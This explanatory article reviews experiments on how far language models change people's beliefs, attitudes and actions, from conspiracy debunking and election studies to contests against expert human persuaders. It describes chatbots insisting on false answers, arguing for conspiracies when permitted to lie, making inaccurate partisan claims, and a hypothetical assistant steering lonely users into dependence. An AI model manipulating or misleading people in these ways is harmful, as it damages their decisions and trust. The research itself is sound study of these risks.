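# How persuasive language models are, and what it costs when they argue for something false

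## What do studies of AI persuasion measure?

AI persuasion is the influence that AI systems have on what people believe, favour or do. Research on it deals mostly with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since about 2023, psychologists, political scientists and AI companies have run experiments that measure how much people's opinions change when a model writes to them or talks with them, on subjects from universal basic income to election fraud. Much of the interest is political, because a campaign could use such a system for propaganda and a public body could use it to talk people out of false beliefs. A less dramatic concern is that chatbots make mistakes and will sometimes argue well for them.

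In an invented case, a tenant asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal against a rent increase. The chatbot says two months, but the correct answer is one. She says she doubts this because a neighbour once had to hurry. The chatbot repeats its answer, cites a housing rule that does not apply to her and explains why the neighbour's case was different. She gives in, files her appeal in the sixth week, and pays the higher rent for a year.

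Her loss depends on three things. The first is the model's error rate, the fraction of its answers that are wrong. The second is how much its arguing changes her belief. On a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), she might have rated the two-month deadline at 35 before the chatbot argued back and at 80 afterwards. The third is the harm the changed belief does, here a year of extra rent. These can vary independently. A model may rarely be wrong and argue very well, and a large shift in someone's belief about a film's release date does almost no harm. Persuasion experiments measure the change in belief but usually don't measure the error rate or the harm.

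When a user disagrees with a chatbot's claim, the chatbot can insist (keep the claim and argue for it) or yield (drop or soften the claim because of the disagreement). Neither is a fault in itself. If the chatbot had been right and the tenant wrong, yielding would have been the mistake.

### How the experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used the standard design on 76,977 adults in the UK. After passing a short writing test and giving some personal details, each participant received one political issue at random, rated three statements about it from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in a text box. Participants were then randomly assigned to different conditions. Some talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a fixed side, some read a 200-word model-written message, and a control group had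 no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the persuaded group's average final rating minus the control group's, statistically adjusted for initial ratings.

Persuasion studies use random assignment because people who choose to argue politics with a chatbot differ from people who don't, and a control group because ratings drift by themselves. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, had a model condense it to one statement, and kept only those who rated their belief in that statement at or above the midpoint of the scale. The control group talked with the same model about something neutral, yet their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by about 1% in one experiment and 3% in the other. Without a control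 group, the researchers would have attributed that drop to the model's arguments.

The meaning of a result also depends on what the control group does. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), a control participant might rate a claim about social media while discussing whether dogs are better than cats. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) instead gave its control group information cards that favoured one side. It therefore measured a chatbot's effect beyond that of the cards, and this effect would look larger if the control group had discussed an unrelated topic.

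Researchers can randomise other things too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) kept the before-and-after ratings and the conversation, and randomised who saw a warning beforehand.

In a conversation, a model can answer the objections a person actually raises, while the writer of a one-off message has to guess them. The model can also insist, which is impossible in a single message. Costello and colleagues chose conversation because two believers in the same conspiracy theory may rely on quite different evidence, and a prewritten rebuttal misses most of it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message.

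### Do participants mean what they say?

When participants answer the same question before and after a chatbot spends several minutes arguing for a position, they can guess which answer the researchers want. This can distort their second answer, which social scientists call an experimenter demand effect. Comparing them with a control group that chatted about pets does not remove the distortion, because the control group had no hint about which answer was wanted.

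Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested the problem directly. They repeated five political-science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers were looking for. The effects stayed the same, and even paying people to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently shift their answers. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that the impact is probably limited.

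A blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), raises the possibility that people in online surveys are too inattentive to notice what researchers want from them. If that is why they don't change their answers to please researchers, the finding carries over badly to AI persuasion, where participants do seem to pay attention. Those in the UK experiments could stop after two turns but averaged seven. Asking the same question twice may also lead people to stick to their first answer or read the repetition as a cue. According to *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, the usual evidence that this is not a serious problem comes from only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers.

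The persuasion studies provide better evidence that participants are not just being polite to the researchers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about social media with an assistant that had a built-in slant. Their opinions shifted although most of them did not notice the slant, which would make it hard for them to go along with it out of politeness. Costello and colleagues contacted participants again after ten days and after two months and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. An effect of politeness alone should have faded by then. Politeness may still account for part of any particular result. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2017), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth proposed estimating how much by deliberately telling participants which answer the researchers want and measuring how far their answers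 move. If an open request shifts ratings by two points, politeness is unlikely to explain a shift of ten.

### What a 10-point shift means

Researchers report persuasive effects in several units, and the choice of unit changes how large an effect looks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the effect of a single conversation in three units. The conversation moved people by an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers recoded one question as a yes-or-no vote, the share of people who sided with the AI rose by 21 percentage points. On an attitude scale, however, a percentage point is one hundredth of the scale's length, so "a 10-point effect" does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

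The standard deviation (SD) is a measure of how widely answers spread. Dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare a five-point scale with a hundred-point one, but the answer then depends on who took part. Costello and colleagues reported a drop of 16.8 points as 1.15 SDs, which implies a spread of about 15 points, narrow partly because the sample contained only believers. In a more mixed group with a spread of 30 points, the same drop would come out at 0.56. (These are the figures as first published. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues corrected the sample behind the main analyses to 2,044 people, and the overall reduction stayed at about 20%.)

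An average also doesn't show whose beliefs changed. Suppose ten tenants rate how strongly they believe in the false two-month deadline, a chatbot then argues for it, and everyone whose final rating is above 50 waits too long.

| | Before | After | Average shift | Tenants who cross 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves a little | ten at 35 | ten at 45 | 10 points | 0 |
| A few move a lot | ten at 35 | eight at 35, two at 85 | 10 points | 2 |
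| Everyone starts near the middle | ten at 45 | ten at 55 | 10 points | 10 |

The average is the same in every row, but the number of missed deadlines ranges from none to ten. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likens a 10-point shift to a drinker going from mildly against beer to lukewarm about it, which matches the top row. The limited data available look more like the middle row. Moore and colleagues asked people to rate their views again after each of the model's messages, and the participants fell into two groups of similar size. One group ended about 4 points from where it began, while the other jumped early, then moved partway back and ended about 44 points away. That analysis covers only 84 people, but it reveals a split that a before-and-after average would not show.

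Some researchers count people who change sides. Akbulut and colleagues separate a "belief flip", where someone crosses 50 toward the side the model argued, from a "strengthening", where someone neutral or already on that side moves further along. They report both as odds ratios, which are easy to misread because the same ratio can describe very different changes in the number of people. If 20 in 100 people who read a card flip, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 33 in 100 chatbot users flip, the odds are 33 to 67, or about 0.5, so the odds ratio is about 2. A rise from 2 people in 100 to 4 also gives an odds ratio of about 2.

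### Beliefs, attitudes and acts

Most of the political experiments measure attitudes, such as support for universal basic income, while the conspiracy experiments measure beliefs. A belief, like the tenant's about the deadline, is true or false, but no fact settles whether to favour or oppose something, although the arguments for it may contain many false claims. Measures of belief are therefore more relevant to how wrong answers affect people.

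A shift in someone's attitude, as measured on a slider, is weak evidence about what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge people to sign real petitions on a separate website, with their names and email addresses. This increased signing, but the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the two effects showed no detectable correlation across versions. The attitude change came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

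### Reasons and manipulation

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" to cover both fair and unfair means. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) put more weight on concealment. An assistant that comforts a lonely user while steering them toward dependence on it serves an aim the user never agreed to, while one that argues openly for a position does not hide its aim.

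El-Sayed and colleagues concede that this distinction is hard to apply in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good medical research and shame the client in the same session. Fair means also don't guarantee a good result. Sound reasons can persuade someone to serve a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. The tenant's case is similar, since the chatbot had no hidden aim and gave reasons, which she weighed. Akbulut and colleagues reserve "manipulation" for the deliberate subversion of someone's reasoning, so an honest mistake does not count, however long the chatbot keeps arguing for it.

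*CogManip* (2026), a set of tests for manipulative behaviour in models, draws the boundary differently. It lists "doubling down" as a manipulation strategy, in which a user points out an error or challenges a claim, and the model plans no compromise in its written reasoning and admits no limitation in its reply. Some cases of insisting would meet this definition. But a model that stands by a correct answer and says how sure it can be is also insisting, and that isn't manipulation.

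### Told to argue, or simply wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they run a huge amount of text through a network of adjustable connections, and an algorithm changes the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding the replies that people prefer. Once the model is in use, people steer it mainly through the prompt, which includes the user's question and instructions from whoever runs the service, which the user usually can't see.

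In nearly all the experiments above, those instructions specified a side to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues told some of their models to "be as persuasive as you can", and Costello and colleagues told theirs to "very effectively persuade" people out of a conspiracy theory. This is instructed advocacy, in which a model argues for a side because its prompt or training directs it to, whatever it would otherwise have said. The tenant's chatbot, which had no such instructions, made an honest error, meaning a false answer given without any instruction to mislead. Current models still make such errors. "Honest" here describes only the instructions and implies nothing about a model's inner life.

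Studies of AI advocacy are only indirect evidence about honest errors, and could overstate or understate how persuasive those errors are. A model prompted to advocate is told to work hard and persist, while an ordinary assistant with a wrong answer may yield at the first objection, so its average effect could be much smaller. But people can discount what a chatbot says if they notice it is trying to persuade them. Participants in the experiment by Velez and colleagues rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 SDs higher on trying to persuade them than a chatbot that talked about autumn. The tenant had less reason to be wary, because she thought she was getting information. The falsehoods probably differ as well. Researchers pick the advocate's side, whereas honest errors arise wherever the model is unreliable, which may often be where users cannot check the answer either.

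The persuasive effect a study measures depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for conspiracy theories with permission to lie. Telling the models to use only accurate information sharply reduced the effect. Neither condition matches an honestly mistaken chatbot, which argues for something false without having been given permission to lie.

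## How far do language models move political opinions and conspiracy beliefs?

In the earliest experiments, people read messages written by a model but did not converse with it. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three of these experiments, run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Two early OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, wrote short messages in favour of a policy, while a control group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing. On a scale from 0 to 100, the messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8. Support for four other policies, including a carbon tax, rose by about 3 points on average. Messages by ordinary people worked about as well, and 94% of those who read a model's message about gun control thought a human had written it. Goldstein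 and colleagues (2024) found that propaganda written by a model of the same generation also shifted attitudes.

Political messages normally shift opinions by two to four points. The main worry at this stage was that a campaign could now produce such text cheaply, quickly and in any quantity.

The experiments in which people conversed with a model produced larger effects. In all of them a prompt told the model which side to take, so they show how persuasive models are when told what to argue. In the conspiracy experiments the model was told to argue for what the evidence supports, whereas the election experiments had no correct side.

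### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, each participant's explanation of why they believed a conspiracy theory and their rating of how strongly they believed it. The model then tried to answer those reasons and change the participant's mind in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes in total.

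Belief fell 16.8 points further than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points further in the second. The smaller figure may be the better guide, because participants in the first experiment first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, which may have led some to name a theory they would not otherwise have thought of. In a supplementary sample of less attentive survey-takers, the difference was 11 points.

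In the first experiment, 27% of believers who argued with the model about their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Nearly three quarters still thought the theory at least as likely to be true as false, though usually with less confidence. The conversations also slightly lowered belief in theories that were not discussed, by about 3 points.

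A professional fact-checker reviewed all 128 claims in a set of representative conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. The main result therefore applies to a model that argued persistently for the true position and made mostly accurate claims.

The effect also appears with another company's model and with more harmful theories. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. Among those who talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against the theory, belief fell 13.1 points more than among people who chatted about working from home. It also fell 9.3 points more than in a third group, who only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory and saw no counter-evidence. That label also made the researchers' preferred answer obvious,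 so the 9.3-point difference is hard to explain as politeness.

In training, a model learns from the many published rebuttals of old conspiracy theories, but a new theory about last week's news has none. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could debunk such new theories. One experiment had 472 participants in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the other had 1,042 after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants held some conspiratorial view of the event. Compared with an irrelevant chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment.

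Those effects are about half the size of the ones for classic theories, as one would expect if much of the persuasion comes from facts. But the available facts don't fully explain them. Another group in each experiment read a list of everything publicly known, and the conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list did for Trump and 6.5 points more for Kirk. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence than it did with classic theories. It devoted more of its replies to urging caution while so much was unknown, and to questions that invited people to examine their reasons. People became less convinced of a plot, but they trusted the official explanation no more than before, perhaps because there hardly was one yet.

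### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues applied the same method to election campaigns in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump about two months before the 2024 election and explained it in writing. Each then spent about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. The researchers gave the chatbot the participant's written reasons and instructed it to be respectful and stick to facts. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew it would try to persuade them.

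*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. (Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* puts the Harris voters' shift at more than two points.) People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became slightly firmer in their support.

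The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. In these experiments, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. *Governing AI Persuasion*, a policy brief by Lin, also reports how many people in Canada changed their stated vote. One in 11 switched to the Liberal leader Mark Carney after talking with a chatbot that favoured him, and one in 13 switched to the Conservative Pierre Poilievre after talking with one that favoured him. These figures come from survey answers, and the researchers did not track how participants actually voted.

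The team also checked thousands of the chatbots' factual claims, using an AI model whose verdicts they had compared with those of professional fact-checkers. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the left-leaning one. Ratings by politically balanced panels of ordinary people showed the same pattern. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told 404 Media (*Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*) that the cause is probably the training data. If the internet contains more inaccurate claims from the right, a model trained on it will reproduce the imbalance.

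The prompt told the models which candidate to support, but it also told them to stay truthful, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. These false claims are therefore closer to honest error than anything else in these experiments, although the pressure to find arguments for a side may have produced some of them. The errors did not obviously make the chatbots more persuasive. In the United States, the pro-Trump chatbot was both less accurate and less persuasive than the one supporting his opponent, but the two chatbots talked to different voters, so the comparison does not show whether accuracy made any difference.

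### Compared with political advertising

Advertising is the usual benchmark for these effects because campaigns already pay for it and political scientists have measured it many times. Vargiu and Nai put its realistic effect on vote choice at less than one percentage point, and Lin gives a range of 0.5 to 2 points. A 10-point shift is much larger, but the gap narrows when the same kind of survey measures both effects.

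| Opinion | Effect of conversation | Effect of advert | Source of the advert figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump voters' preference for Harris | 3.9 points | about 1 point | earlier studies of 2016 and 2020 adverts |
| Legalising psychedelics | 10 to 14 points | about 4.5 points | earlier studies of policy adverts |
| In-state college tuition for illegal immigrants | 20.3 more people in 100 in favour | 13.5 more in 100 | the same survey |
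| Raising the federal minimum wage to $15 | 13.6 more people in 100 not in favour | 5.9 more in 100 | a similar earlier survey, adjusted for differences between participants |

The candidate and psychedelics figures come from Lin's team, who also ran a smaller experiment on a ballot measure in Massachusetts. The tuition and minimum-wage figures come from Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They object to borrowing advert figures from older studies with different participants and settings. In August 2025 they assigned 12,988 Americans to a chatbot, a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds or a control condition, usually an unrelated video. They measured the share of people on the persuader's side afterwards, so their figures refer to people rather than points on a slider. A technical fault made the minimum-wage advert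 appear as a blank page, so they estimated its effect from a previous survey.

On immigration, the chatbots were one and a half times as effective as the advert, compared with the fourfold advantage Lin's team reported among Trump voters. The chatbots also had more time, as a typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the model, several times the length of the video.

The advert brought 13 people in 100 over to a policy in a survey that asked about the policy immediately afterwards. Adverts that shift votes by a point or less in a campaign do not normally have such a large effect. The survey setting probably inflates the chatbot's effect in the same way, so the ratio between the two effects is more informative than either number.

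The ratio seems to have grown recently. An earlier comparison by the same group, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found no difference in persuasiveness between campaign adverts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet across three issues. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to more capable models. That is plausible, since the set-ups were similar, but the surveys also drew on different people at different times.

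A second experiment in November 2025 involved another 6,157 people and the newest models then available. Some people were in a control group, and the others each talked to a chatbot that argued against their existing view. Averaged over both issues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought 18.7 more people in 100 to its side than the control condition did. OpenAI's GPT-5 brought 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 brought 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 brought 11.8. The uncertainty ranges around these averages overlap. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are more precise, and there Claude's 16.7 is clearly ahead of Grok's 10.7. Even Grok's figure is well above the 5.9 estimated for the advert. The models almost never refused to argue for the side they were given. Claude did so in one conversation in the November experiment, setting out both sides instead.

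### Which opinions move most

People's opinions seem to move most on subjects they have heard little about. Rand gives this as the reason chatbots moved voters less in the American election than in the other two. Trump and Harris were very well known after a long campaign, so a chatbot could tell voters little that was new, whereas a Canadian campaign lasts only weeks. The large shifts on psychedelics fit this explanation, and so do the early message experiments, where opinions on assault weapons, a familiar issue, moved half as much as opinions on the smoking ban.

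A comparison within one experiment points the same way. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026), a model scored how much each of 403 participants agreed with the chatbot's position at every turn of the conversation. Participants moved toward the chatbot's position on every topic, but more slowly on political ones. Familiarity may explain the difference, but people may also defend political opinions because their friends or their party share them. Both reasons would make the tenant with the rent increase easier to persuade than a voter, because she had heard only one neighbour's story about the deadline and her identity doesn't depend on it.

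How far people move also depends on their starting position. In the election experiments, opponents of a candidate moved more than supporters. Vargiu and Nai report a similar gap from the 19-model UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the most persuasive set-up moved people by 16 points on average and those who had disagreed by 26. This is partly because someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 10. With written messages, however, Bai and colleagues found that people who were already sympathetic moved more. Their estimates imply that a person who began at 80 moved about 3 points more than one who began at 20, which is a large difference given an average effect of 2 to 4 points. A fixed message may mostly encourage people who already agree, while a conversation can address an opponent's objections, but none of these experiments tested that explanation.

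It is less clear whether models are better at arguing for the left. In the November benchmark, chatbots arguing for the liberal position on immigration or the minimum wage won over 17 to 26 people in 100, depending on the model, while those arguing for the conservative position won over 8 to 12. But every chatbot argued against its participant's existing view, so the two groups of chatbots faced different audiences. Chen and colleagues note that conservatives in the sample might have been easier to persuade, or the choice of issues might have produced the gap. The nearly equal numbers of vote switchers in Canada also count against a general advantage for the left.

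People were harder to move from conspiracy theories that were important to them. Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by only 5.8 points, less than half the overall effect, among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their view of the world. But in the experiment after Kirk's death, people who started out more confident in a conspiracy moved somewhat more, possibly because their belief had more room to fall. The subject of the theory mattered little, and even beliefs about fraud in the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points. Trust mattered more, with larger effects among people who trusted AI and public institutions. Rabb and colleagues found weaker effects in the quarter of their sample who believed most strongly in antisemitic conspiracy theories in general.

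### From opinions to signatures

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether models could also affect what people do. They recruited 14,779 adults in the UK and had models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro argue for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The control group talked with a model about something neutral. In the first experiment, the signing rate after a conversation of about seven minutes was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group. In the second, it was 19.7 points higher.

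The effect on donations was smaller. Participants in the first experiment gave an average of 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition. They were also 11 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with it rather than switch it to another charity.

The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between attitude change and signing (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none) was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few versions, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. There was also little variation in signing to explain, because all eight strategies raised it by 16 to 24 percentage points.

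The result of telling the model to supply plenty of information about the issue is a better reason to think that the two effects have different causes. This strategy was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act produced 21.2, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies produced 23.7. People who said they had learned more from a version of the chatbot had shifted their attitudes more, but they did not sign more often.

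This makes attitude experiments a poor guide to which chatbot would help a campaign most. Many of the extra signers already agreed with the petition and only needed prompting to sign it. A factual mistake, by contrast, can affect what people do by changing what they believe. The tenant already wanted to appeal but missed the deadline because the chatbot had convinced her it was on a different date.

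## Do language models persuade better than people?

Chatbots were more persuasive than adverts in those surveys, but a human persuader is a harder test because a person, unlike an advert, can answer objections. In 2024, models were about as persuasive as ordinary people. In 2026, they beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers, at least in typed conversations with strangers. Researchers told all of these models which side to argue, so the results don't measure how persuasive models are when they make honest mistakes.

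### Rough parity, 2024 to 2025

In April 2024, the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. The company chose 28 subjects on which few people have firm views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each. Three people wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim, knowing that the most persuasive writer would earn a bonus. Several of Anthropic's models wrote arguments of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and then rated their support again.

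The human arguments had the highest average score, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Most readers changed their rating by one point or not at all, whether a person or a model had written the argument. The comparison was slightly unfair to the models, because Anthropic averaged their results over four prompts and a campaign would use only the most persuasive one, which allowed the model to make up facts. But the human writers were not experts in persuasion, which favoured the models.

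*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports an experiment with 4,955 participants in which GPT-4's messages on divisive American issues were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025, with 12 comparisons between models and people and 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

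The results varied widely, and Hölbling and colleagues attribute about three quarters of that variation to real differences between the studies. One difference was the human side of the comparison. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* used a human debate opponent, Goldstein and colleagues used existing propaganda, and *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used paid human persuaders in a quiz experiment.

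Hölbling and colleagues also tested whether the choice of model, the format or the topic explained the variation between studies. None did so alone, but together they accounted for 82% of it. Models did better against people in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, uses this result to explain why newer models, tested in conversation, have outperformed people. The analysis only weakly supports that explanation, though it may be right. It estimates six quantities from 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 once format and topic are held constant, which is hard to believe.

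### The contests of 2026

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against much stronger human opponents in live conversation. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. The positions included returning the Parthenon Marbles and raising the state pension age. A website then matched the participant with a model or a human persuader, without revealing which, for a typed conversation that usually lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The persuading models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to argue mainly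 by supplying information.

Some of the human persuaders were ordinary survey-takers. Others were invited after finishing in roughly the top tenth of a three-week tournament with 1,154 competitors. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.

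| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect compared with control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 | none | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
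| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 1 week's notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Everyone except the ordinary people competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned about £8 more per conversation, depending on how well they did relative to the AI. The debaters chose the ten positions by voting for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other persuader had to argue the same ones.

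The AI's effect was about 13 points. Debating experience seems to have helped little, since the tournament winners, ordinary people selected for their skill at this task, came within about a point of the debaters. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners.

The AI's lead of about five points came with a large difference in how many people changed their minds. Among participants who began opposed to the position, 48% changed sides after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. The AI's lead was also widest among people who disagreed at the start. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone three quarters of the way up.

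Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the debaters catch up by inviting them back to train with a coaching tool. Forty-three returned for two four-hour sessions, in which they could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. In the next contest they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 in the first contest by the same calculation. (The 4.6 in the table compares the debaters with the AI's average over three experiments.) The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a debater.

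No individual person seems to have been as persuasive as the AI. Across the first two experiments, the researchers estimated an effect for each of 275 human persuaders. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Each person's estimate is very uncertain, since a debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. The method also pulls each estimate toward the group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. But without that adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates (the coached debaters have two each) were significantly above the AI's, and chance alone would produce about 16 if people and the AI were equally persuasive.

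### Raising money for Save the Children

In the petition experiments, there was no detectable link between how well a chatbot changed attitudes and how well it got people to act, so changing opinions better than people do doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will also change behaviour better. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recruited 18 canvassers for their fourth experiment from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants talked for about ten minutes with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A control group had a neutral conversation before making the same choice.

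In the paper's first version, from June 2026, people who had talked with Claude gave 17.2 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The researchers describe the AI as "nearly 3x more effective", but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 13 pence. The 10.8 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is better established, with a plausible range of 6 to 15 pence. Claude got 6 more people in 100 to give something, and its donors gave about 13 pence more each. The effect on donations was no longer detectable at a follow-up some months later.

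The amounts are also very small. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that giving away part of a £1 bonus resembles an ordinary decision to donate. AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors in its real campaigns for Save the Children, or about £36.50 each. Persuading someone to give that much of their own money may take skills that asking for part of a £1 bonus doesn't test.

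### Typed chats with strangers

Canvassers normally talk to people face to face, but in these experiments they had to type, could not paste in prepared text and could not begin a reply until the other person had finished theirs. These rules kept AI-generated text out of the human messages, but they also slowed people down and may have made them less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which attentive listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive. Those findings suggest that a human advantage in speech might be modest, but they don't show how a canvasser on the doorstep would compare with an AI.

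The people in the contests also didn't know their persuaders. A doctor messaging a patient or a friend urging someone to vote can draw on an existing relationship, so the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to them. The contests also left out salespeople and negotiators, whose work often involves a price or a threat to walk away as well as arguments. The AI led by 3.0 to 9.6 points on all ten policy positions, but these cover a narrow range of subjects in one country.

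The participants had agreed to the conversation, and the researchers paid them for it. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion", because a canvasser must first stop someone from shutting the door. Simon also thinks that getting a person's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. The contests didn't test this skill, which is part of what a firm pays canvassers for, so a campaign could not assume that replacing canvassers with chatbots would bring in more money.

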